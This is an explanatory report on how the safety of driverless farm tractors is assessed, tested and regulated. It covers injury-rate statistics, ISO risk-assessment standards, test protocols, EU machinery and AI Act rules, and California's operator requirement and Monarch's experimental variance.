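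Searching news reports for the word "driverless" doesn't solve the shortage of injury data, because a careless search could include deaths that didn't involve automation. WIBW's *Driverless tractor kills SE Kan. Man* reports that a driverless Allis-Chalmers 190 hit a 73-year-old man and a pickup truck in Kansas. That model dates from the 1960s, so "driverless" almost certainly meant that the tractor was rolling or running with nobody in the seat.

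Because there are so few accident reports, the best-described failures come from tests such as Torrance's, in which an automatic turn continued towards a fence. Companies have mostly published hours of operation instead. Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors, reported 760 hours "with zero incidents of any kind", according to The Robot Report. Blue White Robotics, which makes farm vehicles autonomous, claimed more than 10,000 hours of safe operation (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022).

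### How little a clean record proves

Suppose injuries happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of having none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 1 in 20 records of that length would be clean. The table shows this bound for the two companies' figures and for an invented record of 50,000 hours.

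| Record without an injury | 95% upper bound on the injury rate |
|---|---|
| 760 hours (Monarch) | 1 per 250 hours |
| 10,000 hours (Blue White) | 1 per 3,300 hours |
| 50,000 hours (invented) | 1 per 17,000 hours |

After 50,000 hours without an injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is about 3 ÷ 50,000, or 6 injuries per 100,000 hours. If 1,000 such tractors each worked 1,000 hours a year, a rate consistent with that record could still mean 60 people injured a year.

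Assessing the risk of death takes far more data. If a farm worker works 2,000 hours a year, HSE's rate of 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers comes to about one death per 25 million hours. To show with the same confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would need to run for about 74 million hours without a death, which would take the 1,000 tractors 74 years. The comparison is rough because HSE's rate includes deaths that have nothing to do with vehicles, but 50,000 hours would still be far too few with a better benchmark.

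A single injury would raise the upper bound on the injury rate only to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of hours, so 50,000 hours with one injury would still be better evidence of safety than 10,000 hours with none.

The formula also assumes that the machine will keep working in similar conditions. Monarch's trial in California covered spraying and weeding, and the regulator barred workers from coming within 16 feet of the tractor. The company's chief of staff argued that this made it impossible to gather meaningful data on worker safety, according to Agri-Pulse. The restriction sensibly protected workers, but hours driven in an empty field are weak evidence of how a tractor behaves near people.

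A tractor's injury-free record in a quiet field is weaker evidence of safety in places where people come near it more often. Suppose somebody comes near the tractor once every 100 hours in the field. Over 50,000 hours that makes 500 encounters, and if none causes an injury, the upper bound on the risk is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6% per encounter. In an orchard where somebody comes near every hour, the same 0.6% allows up to one injury per 167 hours, which is 100 times the hourly rate it allows in the field.

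### How a risk assessment works

Designers cannot wait for millions of hours of operation to produce injury data, so they assess each hazard separately. Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, they define how and where people will use the machine, identify the hazards, and estimate the risk of each. If a risk is too high, they first try to design the hazard out, then add guards or other protection, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. They then repeat the assessment, because a change may create a new hazard.

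When a driverless tractor pulls a disc harrow while a worker checks the soil, the hazard is the moving machine. Severity is high because the discs could kill. Exposure is how often somebody is in the danger area. The designer also has to estimate how likely the tractor is to fail to detect the worker, and whether the worker could get out of the way.

Engineers can organise these estimates in several ways. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each part of the machine could fail, then score how severe the result would be, how often the failure will occur and how hard it is to detect. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), they examine what a fault would do in different working situations, such as a steering failure beside a ditch.

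ISO 25119, the standard for safety-related control systems on farm machinery, uses HARA. This method rates severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. At C1, more than 99% of people could prevent the harm, and at C2, more than 90% could. At C3, the average person generally could not.

Together, the ratings determine the performance level that the control system must reach, from *a* (the least demanding) to *e*. Below *a*, ordinary quality management is enough. To reach a higher level, designers use more reliable parts, add a second channel in case the first fails, add self-checks and develop the software more strictly. ISO 13849, a general standard for machine controls, uses the same five letters and sets level *d* at less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Proving that rate in the field would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure,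 so engineers mostly calculate it from the failure rates of components.

Controllability changes when nobody is aboard. If the steering fails, a driver in the seat may brake on feeling the tractor swerve. A remote supervisor is unlikely to help in time, because people in Ezeagba's experiment took about 16 seconds to deal with a warning. The only other person who could prevent the harm is the person in danger, who may be facing away from the tractor.

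| A steering fault that could kill | Exposure | Controllability | Approximate level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver aboard | Nearly all the time (E4) | Most drivers could stop in time (C2) | *d* |
| Nobody aboard, among fruit pickers | Nearly all the time (E4) | Pickers could not reliably escape (C3) | *e* |
| Nobody aboard, in a closed field | Rare (E1) | A visitor could not reliably escape (C3) | *b* |

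Removing the driver can therefore raise or lower the required level, depending on who else is nearby. The last row applies only while the field stays closed. If the farmer later sends workers in to pull weeds, the exposure rating changes even though the tractor is the same.

ISO 25119 also deals mainly with faults, so a high performance level does not prove that a tractor can detect people. ISO 21448, which began as a specification for road vehicles, covers sensors that miss someone while working as designed. agrifoodTEF's *Assessment of Hazard and Risk for Autonomous Agricultural Robots* describes a European testing service that can use ISO 25119, ISO 21448 or ISO 13849.

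### Where the numbers come from

Controllability is one of several ratings that engineers have to guess. Shutske, Sandner and Jamieson (2023), in *Risk Assessment Methods for Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, surveyed engineers and researchers who work on these machines. They conclude that FMEA and HARA are useful starting points but rely on data that don't yet exist for autonomous machines, including controllability and how often incidents happen.

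*Safety of Automated Agricultural Machineries* (Aby and Issa, 2023), a systematic review, reaches a similar conclusion. Aby and Issa screened 1,209 papers, followed up citations and ended with 62 papers from 2012 to 2022. Of these, 48 dealt with how machines perceive their surroundings, 9 with assessing or reducing risk and only 5 with human factors. They also describe a survey in which most engineers used fewer risk analysis methods for highly automated machines than for conventional ones, although the newer machines are less well understood.

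Accident records from conventional tractors can partly make up for the lack of injury data. Aby and Issa cite work by Sandner and others, who found these records unsuitable for setting the scores in an FMEA of an automated machine, but useful for generating the situations that a HARA should consider. This division is sensible because designers can learn from past run-overs that children ride on tractors and that people start them while standing on the ground, but cannot use those accidents to predict how often a camera will miss a child.

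*Safety Risk Assessment of an Autonomous Agricultural Machine* applied the standards to TerraPreta, a robot that plants cover crops. Three engineers who had helped make the robot compared its functions with the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 and found that half complied. The researchers then used ISO 12100 to look for risks during planting. They rated lifting seed bags into the hopper as moderately hazardous, using an established formula for safe lifting.

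The study concludes that the guidelines in ISO 18497 are not sufficient to guarantee safe operation. The 50% figure doesn't establish this, because it measures how well the robot meets the standard, not whether the standard is adequate. Aby and Issa give better reasons. The 2018 edition covered work in the field but left out repairs, road travel and climbing on and off. In the US figures for 2018, 25 of the 146 people killed were constructing, repairing or cleaning something. ISO has since replaced the 2018 edition.

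Under ISO 12100, accident history is one source of information, and designers should not assume that a machine with few recorded accidents is safe. The study's further claim that the standard needs past failure data, and so cannot effectively reduce the risks of a new machine, is therefore too strong. The TerraPreta team found the lifting hazard without any accident data for the robot. Missing data are a much bigger obstacle to estimating how likely an accident is than to noticing that it could happen.

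Without data, experts disagree widely. For the doctoral dissertation *Exploring the current methods used to improve the safety of autonomous agricultural machines*, Aby (2024) asked people to score 24 possible incidents from 0 to 5 with a conventional method. The standard deviation averaged 1.25 for probability, 0.93 for severity and 1.13 for "completion", which seems to mean the chance that an incident ends in harm. If one assessor scored a standard deviation above 3 on all three measures and another scored a standard deviation below 3, multiplying each assessor's scores, as FMEA does, would give about 69 and 7.

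The disagreement almost vanished with a more quantitative method that Aby proposes, but Aby tested it on only three incidents. People who put the same figures into the same calculation will agree even if the figures are wrong, and Aby acknowledges that the new method is also limited by the lack of data.

Until better data exist, the quality of a risk assessment depends largely on who takes part. Shutske, in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, recommends that engineers work through possible accidents with dealers, service staff and operators. A picker may know that people eat lunch under a particular row of trees, which an engineer would be unlikely to guess.

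### Recording encounters and close calls

Shutske and ten colleagues proposed a way to gather the missing data in a 2025 paper from the SAFER AG workshops on farm robots. Shutske calls operating hours only "a START". Under the proposal, the machine would also log its close calls and successful stops, along with the conditions at the time. The group suggests removing the companies' identities and pooling the records by task and sensor type, such as all tractors that use lidar during tillage.

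A useful log entry for an encounter between the tractor and a person would include the distance at which the tractor first detected the person, its speed, the light and dust conditions, and the gap left when it stopped. If the average gap shrinks from 6 metres at noon to 2 metres at dusk, the farm can slow the tractor in the evening before it hits anybody. Encounters are much more common than injuries, so a pattern like this could appear within a season.

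The log has a serious gap because it omits anyone the tractor did not detect. A second sensor makes it possible to estimate how many people were missed. Suppose that over a season a camera records 90 people near the tractor and a lidar records 80, including 75 of those the camera recorded. The lidar therefore detected 83% of the camera's 90. If it detected the same share of everyone near the tractor, its 80 detections imply that about 96 people were there. The two sensors together recorded 95, so they missed about one person.

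Dust can blind both sensors at once, so this estimate is a minimum. Farms would also need reports from workers who had to jump out of the way, and someone to review random stretches of video.

Pooling data gives small manufacturers more evidence than they could gather alone, but an average can hide a bad product. Suppose five makers contribute equal numbers of encounters. Four of their systems miss one person in 10,000 and the fifth misses one in 100. The pooled rate is about one in 480, which is much higher than the rate for the first four systems and much lower than the rate for the fifth. Even tractors with the same lidar may perform differently because they may run very different software. A regulator or an independent body would need to see each maker's results, even if the public saw only the pooled ones.

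Companies may resist that. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025), also from the SAFER AG workshops, lists intellectual property concerns among the barriers to research, along with long timelines and a lack of funding. Agri-Pulse reported that Emily Bryson, a scientist at California's pesticide regulator, warned that state agencies could not sift so much data and that it might be obsolete by the time they had it. Makers could reduce the volume by sending summaries and keeping full recordings only for close calls.

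### Borrowing data from other industries

Mining has a far longer record with driverless vehicles than farming does. According to Precision Farming Dealer, an industry association told California's regulators that more than 900 autonomous mining trucks had covered 90 million miles since 1994 without a system-related injury that caused anyone to miss work. If the trucks averaged 15 mph, they ran for 6 million hours, and the upper bound on the rate is one such injury per 2 million hours.

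Shutske also regards mining and construction as the closest parallels to farming, because both have introduced driverless machines slowly and in well-defined areas. The case for using their data is that some of the technology is similar, and that ignoring millions of hours of experience would make farm machines seem less well understood than they are.

The argument against applying mine data to farms is that a mine controls who enters. Its workers are trained, its haul roads are clear of vegetation, and no public footpath crosses it. Seven of the 29 people who died in British agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2025/26 were members of the public. "System-related" may also exclude accidents that investigators blamed on a person, and farmers need to know about those accidents.

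Data from mines can help a tractor designer estimate how often parts such as a lidar, a brake valve or a radio fail after months of dust and vibration, but they cannot show how well the lidar detects a child in maize or how often a child is there.

Simulation could supply some of the rare situations. Igino Cafiero of John Deere told the California committee that it could supplement field trials, according to Agri-Pulse. A computer can repeat an encounter at dusk thousands of times with small changes, but only if somebody thought to include that encounter and modelled the dust and the crop realistically. Staged encounters with dummies on working farms can check whether the simulation has left out situations or modelled them poorly. A tractor that meets 20 dummies a day would complete the 500 encounters from the earlier example in 25 days instead of 50,000 hours.

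## Safety standards, testing and market approval

A manufacturer's design file contains its risk assessment, drawings, test results and user instructions. If a person drives a tractor to the field, climbs out of the cab and leaves the tractor to cultivate on its own, ISO classes it as semi-autonomous. Before selling such a tractor, the manufacturer has to choose which standards to follow, test the design and satisfy the law. The standards are voluntary, but following the right ones makes it much easier to show that a machine is legal.

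### How the standards fit together

ISO divides safety standards for machinery into three types:

- *General (type A)*: principles for all machines, such as the method of risk assessment in ISO 12100.
- *Aspect-specific (type B)*: one aspect of safety across many machines, such as noise or, in ISO 18497, automation.
- *Machine-specific (type C)*: detailed requirements for one kind of machine. These take precedence if they differ from ISO 18497.

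ISO 18497-1 gives design principles for operator presence, start-up, modes, lights and sounds, alarms, monitoring, and faults. It leaves the detailed requirements to machine-specific standards. No such standard exists yet for driverless cultivation, so the manufacturer must decide details such as the top speed with a disc harrow attached and justify them in its own risk assessment.

Few machine-specific standards exist yet. AEM's *How Industry Standards Are Shaping the Future of Autonomous Equipment* lists ISO 3991, for robotic livestock feeding systems, and ISO 10975, which covers an example tractor's automatic steering only while someone is aboard.

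A standard for driverless cultivation is at an early stage. Hipp and Hummel (2024), in *Rechtliche Grundlagen*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, reported that European manufacturers were drafting one to submit to ISO in 2025. According to ISO, the vote on whether to start work on its proposed standard, ISO 26604-1, closed on 4 May 2026. The standard would cover ploughing, mechanical weeding and land levelling in fields, orchards, vineyards and greenhouses, but not public roads, self-learning software, or applying products to the crop or soil.

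According to ISO, the proposed scope also excludes machines that require or allow an operator on board to help complete a cycle of autonomous soil work. If the example tractor cultivates most of the field alone but lets a driver finish the headlands, it seems to fall outside the scope. It might be covered if the driver uses the cab only for other jobs. Some of the hybrid tractors that manufacturers expect to sell over the next few years could therefore lack a machine-specific standard even after ISO finishes this standard.

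ISO 24882, a standard for protecting farm and earth-moving machinery against cyberattacks, was still a draft in January 2026, according to DIN's *Agricultural machinery, tractors, and earth-moving machinery*.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a machine meets its specification, while validation checks that a machine built to that specification suits its real use. Suppose the specification requires a tractor to stop short of a seated dummy from 12 km/h on dry ground. Testers can verify this by driving the tractor at the dummy. To validate it, they have to check whether those test conditions represent the farms where the tractor will be used, where workers might mostly kneel, often on wet clay.

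The main clause of ISO 18497-4, on verification methods and validation principles, takes up about four pages. About 30 pages of annexes follow, with information on the physical properties of people and objects, environmental influences, test objects and example test procedures. Makers can use the annexes to develop simulations as well as physical tests.

All of the annexes in ISO 18497-4 are guidance. This suits a standard that has to work for both a small weeding robot and a large tractor, but it means two makers could follow it and run quite different tests. A buyer would need to know what each maker tested as well as which standard it followed.

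### What testers measure

There is no internationally recognised certification for farm robots, according to Piovaccari and colleagues. Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) has its own tests for tractors that work with an operator in or near the field. In France, the research institute INRAE and robot manufacturers developed four protocols under the name Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA).

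| Test | Set-up | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| NARO, manual mode | Flat, paved surface | How the tractor behaves, and how long the operator takes to set it to autonomous mode |
| NARO, detection | Obstacles in front of and behind the tractor | Whether it warns and stops without contact |
| NARO, remote control | Includes a communication failure | Whether the safety functions work |
| NARO, field work | Rectangular field of at least 50 by 20 metres | Whether the tractor is safe and workable, including when the operator defines its zone |
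| ARPA 1 | Standard obstacle ahead, then to each side | Whether the robot warns and stops |
| ARPA 2 | Stationary robot in a chamber with fog or rain | Whether it detects the obstacle at the edge of each zone |
| ARPA 3 | Whale-shaped field with sharp and blunt corners | Whether the robot keeps to its path, and what it does when the path crosses the boundary |
| ARPA 4 | Heated child dummy in a field or orchard | Whether the robot and its implement stop before contact |

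ARPA 2 includes a run in fog or rain with no obstacle, which should show whether the weather alone causes false detections. The whale-shaped field is also a harder test of staying within the boundary than NARO's rectangular one.

NARO also has an optional test of whether a tractor is prevented from starting when somebody is in the hazard zone. Leaving this test optional is a weakness, because a restart beside a worker can be very dangerous.

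Torrance took a broader approach in the Australian student project, borrowing from mining and transport standards. The tests covered perception, guidance, headland turns, and the driver's ability to override the automation. The John Deere 6120R scored 8.3 out of 10 overall. Torrance also wrote tests for obstacle detection but could not run them because the available tractors lacked it.

An overall score can hide a dangerous weakness. If the four groups counted equally, a tractor with full marks in three of them and 3.2 out of 10 for perception would also score 8.3. The 6120R sounded a collision alarm but kept turning towards a fence, and a driverless tractor that did this should fail whatever its average. A better scheme would set a minimum for each safety test and use the overall score only to compare tractors that meet every minimum.

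A pass is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times the testers repeated the test. If a tractor stops for a dummy in all ten trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss.

VDMA set up a task force that, according to Hipp and Hummel, aims for test results that give the probability of detection and specify the sensor, software, test conditions, object and distance. A farmer could then learn, for example, that a system detects a kneeling adult at 9 metres in dust 97% of the time, instead of only that it passed the test.

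There is no common international test for robot tractors yet, and one is unlikely soon. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run voluntary tractor tests since 1959, and participating countries recognise each other's results. OECD's *Tractor Codes Sub-Working Groups* (2025) describes a group on robot tractors, chaired by Türkiye, that is exploring whether a common test code is feasible. In December 2025 the group was still refining its scope.

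### Which European law applies

The example tractor has a cab, so it probably needs type approval, in which a national authority approves a design before the maker can sell vehicles built to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) governs type approval for tractors and lists requirements such as structural integrity and maximum design speed. Piovaccari and colleagues point out that it does not address autonomous vehicles. CEMA, the European manufacturers' association, reports in *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released* that an assessment of the law a few years ago found it too early to set road requirements for autonomous tractors.

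A cabless robot that needs no type approval is covered instead by the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, although some papers still give the original date of 14 January, which has since been corrected. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before the new regulation applies. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland.

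The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes tractors covered by the type-approval law, along with systems designed for them, but it covers machinery mounted on those tractors. A tractor with a cab that cultivates all night by itself therefore seems to be exempt from the EU's most detailed rules on supervising autonomous machines, while a much smaller robot has to meet them. A regulator might argue that the driverless equipment counts as mounted machinery, but the regulation is unclear on this.

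If the maker also sells a cabless version of the tractor, that version goes through these steps:

1. The maker assesses the risks, including foreseeable misuse and any software updates it already plans.
2. It removes hazards where possible, adds protection against the rest, and warns users about any remaining risks.
3. It completes the design file. For an autonomous machine, the file also describes what the sensor-based safety system can and cannot do, and how the maker developed and tested it.
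4. The maker assesses whether the machine meets the law, or an outside body does so.
5. The maker signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and puts the machine on sale.

Harmonised standards make the fourth step easier. If a machine follows a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Makers of farm robots cannot rely on every part of ISO 18497 for this presumption. CEN's *prEN ISO 18497-3*, a listing for the European version of the part on operating zones, records a February 2026 decision to reject it. A maker can still follow that part, but has to show separately that its boundary system complies with the law.

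### What the supervisor must see and do

In the Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machinery is mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent interaction. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function, through which a person watches it remotely from time to time and gives it limited orders. The European Union sets these conditions:

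- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The machine alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, including impending ones.
- The supervisor can remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but can do nothing else through this function.
- These actions work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
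- The machine cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

Taken literally, the fourth condition would disable the remote stop whenever the video failed, which is when a supervisor might want it. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. A sensible design would block remote starting without video, keep the stop command available, and stop the machine automatically if the video did not return.

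The permitted actions are also narrower than some products offer. Approving a restart is clearly permitted, but drawing a path round a fallen branch may not be, unless that counts as moving the machine to a safe position. Adjusting the working speed from an app, as John Deere's system allows, is not permitted, though a type-approved tractor may not have to comply with these limits.

Remote driving comes under separate rules. The Machinery Regulation treats a person who guides a machine by remote control as its driver, and requires the machine to stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time. The heartbeat signal on a remote-controlled mower works in much the same way.

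The requirements are less clear about what must happen when a supervisor's connection drops. AgXeed's tractor can work for up to 20 minutes without a connection. Short gaps might be allowed because the supervisor need not watch the machine constantly, but under a strict reading the machine would have to stop as soon as it could no longer send alerts. The clause on the supervisory function sets no response time and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

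The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives an order. Depending on the risk assessment, it must also work in an enclosed zone with perimeter protection, detect nearby people, animals and other obstacles, or do both. If a supervisor mistakenly approves a restart, the tractor should therefore still stop for a person its sensors detect. It seems doubtful that a supervisor may allow the machine to drive over an object its safety system still classifies as a hazard, even one that is probably an empty fertiliser bag.

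### When an outside body assesses the software

Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, because the European Union considers that they know the design best. For some safety equipment, the law requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state.

| Safety equipment | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Built-in system that follows fixed rules written by engineers | The maker |
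| Separately sold device that detects people | The maker, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Safety system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning | A notified body |

The notified body can examine a representative machine, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check a single unit. If the learning system is built into the robot, the notified body assesses only that system.

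The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", which matters for farm robots because their camera software typically learns to recognise people before sale, then stays the same until the next update. On a narrow reading, only software that keeps learning during use is self-evolving. Piovaccari and colleagues appear to take a broader view, in which machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems need official certification. The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but a cautious maker would ask a notified body before relying on it.

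The Machinery Regulation also prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. An obstacle detector that became less sensitive after 100 false stops for thistles would be hard to reconcile with this rule, even though the farmer might welcome the change.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products for which sector laws impose the requirements instead.

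The European Commission must now add requirements equivalent to those in the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European policy on workplace risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that makers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers can use those written for the AI Act.

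The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component, requiring that the software be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person would qualify. The European Union excludes software that serves only automation, convenience or performance, so a program that only plans efficient headland turns would not qualify.

Type-approved tractors were already on the list of products covered by sector laws, so the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new tractor rules on AI safety components. As a result, neither the example tractor nor its cabless version needs a separate AI Act assessment now. The AI Act's human-oversight requirements may eventually apply to both, but only the machinery rules have a deadline.

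### The United States

The United States appears to have no federal approval specific to driverless farm machines. Federal agencies certify engines for emissions and authorise radio equipment, so the example tractor would still need some federal paperwork. Workplace safety rules apply mainly to employers. A maker can apparently sell the tractor without any federal agency reviewing how it detects people or what its supervisor sees.

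The ISO standards are voluntary for American makers, but a company that ignores them may find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. The EU also lets many makers assess their own machines. The main difference is that a European authority can demand the design file, check it against detailed legal requirements, and order the maker to withdraw or recall an unsafe machine.

### Who is responsible for a kit or an update

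The Machinery Regulation makes anyone who substantially modifies a machine responsible as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The table applies these criteria to a cabless robot.

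| Change | Who is responsible as manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The maker installs an update that its risk assessment already covers | The maker |
| A dealer replaces a broken camera with an identical one | The maker |
| A dealer installs other software that might affect compliance | The dealer |
| A farmer adds an unplanned system that makes the robot more dangerous and needs new protective devices linked to its safety controls | The farmer |

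Dealers face a stricter test than farmers, because any modification that might affect compliance makes a distributor responsible. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt, but anyone who uses one for a farm business counts as a professional.

A software update can be a significant change even if the hardware stays the same. For example, if an update raises a robot's top speed from 8 to 12 km/h, its stopping distance grows from 2.3 to 4.4 metres, assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s². The existing camera may then not detect people far enough ahead. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover updates that the maker foresees. If the maker did not plan for the higher speed and the robot needs a longer-range sensor, the maker has to assess the robot again.

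The definition may leave a gap. An update that makes the detector less sensitive could increase the risk to people without obviously requiring a new protective device. If no new device is required, the update would not count as a substantial modification, although the machine would still have to meet the safety requirements it met when new.

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify its installed safety software and record changes to it. The machine must keep the record of safety software versions for five years and data on its safety-related decisions for one year. These records are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so an injured worker might need another legal route to obtain them.

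Responsibility is less clear when somebody fits a driverless kit to an older tractor, because the rule on substantial modification in machinery law does not cover type-approved tractors. The kit supplier could still be responsible for any parts sold as safety components, such as a device that detects people. The installer might be responsible for installation faults, depending on the contract and national law.

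Stopping distance also depends on the tractor's condition. If worn brakes halve its deceleration from 2 to 1 m/s², the tractor needs just over 7 metres to stop from 12 km/h instead of 4.4, and could hit somebody even with a kit that worked safely on a new tractor. A buyer should ask the supplier for a written list of the tractor models it has assessed and the braking performance it assumed. The buyer should then have somebody measure the stopping distance after installation, with the heaviest implement attached.

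### Whether a supervisor will cope

Critics can object that meeting every legal requirement shows only that the maker followed a design process, not that an actual supervisor will notice a fault, understand it and respond in time. The test procedures above partly support this objection. The French protocols test only the robot. The Japanese protocols time the operator setting the tractor to autonomous mode and check that the controls are workable, but do not appear to test whether somebody notices a problem after three hours of supervision.

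A requirement for a complete and accurate view also allows very different designs. A manufacturer could plausibly claim that either display in Nunoo's sprayer experiment gives a complete view, but people identified more faults correctly with the display that included boom video. Only a test with people would reveal such a difference.

Rule-makers can reply that a safe machine should not depend on a supervisor's alertness. The European Union requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and to ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Clearing alerts out of habit, without looking, is a foreseeable error, so the manufacturer's technical file should explain how the machine stays safe when a supervisor does this.

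This works well when a person steps in front of a tractor with functioning sensors. It works less well when dust hides the person from both the sensors and the supervisor's camera, and it does not help with faults the machine cannot detect, such as a broken tine, which somebody has to notice.

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* describes ISO 25366, a draft method for verifying automated and autonomous controls with established techniques from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The method is intended for earth-moving machines but can apply to other off-road machinery. According to ISO, it was still a working draft when a comment period closed on 10 January 2026, so makers cannot yet rely on it.

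A similar test for farm machines could put 20 people in front of the real supervision screen for a full shift and stage 15 hazards for each. If nobody missed any of the 300 hazards, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1%, or somewhat higher because each person would face several hazards. The maker would also have to specify how many machines each person supervised and what else they were doing. A good result from someone supervising two robots at a desk would be weak evidence about a farmer who answers alerts while driving a combine.

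## Laws that require an operator at the controls

California's workplace safety rules require farm vehicles to have an operator at the controls, so a farm there can legally buy a driverless tractor but break the law by using it without one. Federal workplace law has no such requirement for farm vehicles. According to Agri-Pulse, Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau complained to regulators that the state's rule covers only agriculture, while similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides.

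California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes the rules and can grant permanent exemptions, called variances. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, enforces the rules and can grant temporary variances for experiments.

### What section 3441(b) requires

Section 3441(b) of California's safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" when it is moving under its own power. *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022), a Cal/OSHA memo, dates the first version of the rule to about 1960 and the present wording to 1977. The board reviewed the rule in 1985 and kept it.

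Accounts of the rule's purpose differ. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA official defends driverless tractor ban before stepping down* links it to driverless tomato harvesters that followed furrows in the soil, while another Agri-Pulse article cites rollovers and drivers jumping off moving machines. Both could be right, since the state changed the rule several times.

The operator may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if the controls are within reach. Only a furrow-guided machine may work with its operator on the ground, and it has to meet four conditions:

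- The operator has a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby.
- The brake, the throttle and any steering controls extend to within easy reach of the operator's station.
- The operator is no more than 10 feet (3 metres) from those controls and does not have to climb over anything to use them.
- The machine travels at no more than 2 mph (3.2 km/h).

The 2 mph and 10-foot limits make sense for a machine that has to be stopped with levers on the machine itself. A person walking at 1.4 m/s gains only 0.5 m/s on a machine moving away at 2 mph, so closing a 10-foot gap takes 6 seconds, during which the machine travels 5.4 metres. At 3.1 mph, the person would hardly gain on it at all. With a reliable wireless stop, the operator doesn't need to catch up, but the exception doesn't allow for one. It also excludes satellite-guided robots, however slowly they move.

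### A first refusal, then an experiment

In May 2019 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) refused a November 2018 request from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers to let operators work from outside highly automated machines, provided they followed the manufacturer's instructions. Cal/OSHA had advised the board that the technology was still emerging and had very little safety data. The proposed wording was easy to reject because it would have let each manufacturer set its own safety conditions. The board listed eight topics for an advisory committee to discuss, including protection for workers near the machines, but did not set up a committee.

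The electric-tractor maker Monarch tried another route. It began working with Cal/OSHA on an experimental variance in January 2020 and received one on 6 August 2021. The variance covered three tractors at two vineyards, Wente in Livermore and Crocker & Starr in St Helena. They could do only listed jobs, such as mowing and spraying, at up to 3.1 mph. The experiment had three stages:

1. For at least 500 hours and at least a year, a trained operator stayed on the tractor.
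2. For another 500 hours, and with work in all four seasons, the tractor could run with nobody aboard. An operator on site had to be able to watch its video at all times and stop it remotely.
3. The tractor could continue under an on-site operator who monitored the video, while Monarch reported to Cal/OSHA every six months.

In the second stage, the operator had to check the video whenever the tractor detected an obstacle, and at least twice an hour. At 3.1 mph a tractor can travel about 1.5 miles in half an hour, so the routine checks could catch a tractor drifting off its line or a loose hose, but protecting people in its path depended on the sensors. The tractor had to warn people 16 to 33 feet ahead, start slowing when anybody was 7 to 16 feet away, and stop before anybody came within 7 feet. After an emergency stop, the operator had to speak to somebody standing at the tractor before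 it could move again, which is a sensible safeguard against restarting it based on video alone.

Monarch could count 500 hours of earlier work towards the first stage and moved to the second in January 2022. Cal/OSHA staff visited on 17 February and found that workers had been taken out of the field where the tractors were running. According to Berg, this defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out whether the tractors could avoid people.

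The original conditions allowed workers in the field if they had training and reflective vests, but banned headphones and naps. Monarch later complained that Cal/OSHA kept workers 16 feet away. The original conditions required neither that distance nor an empty field, so Cal/OSHA may have tightened them after the visit.

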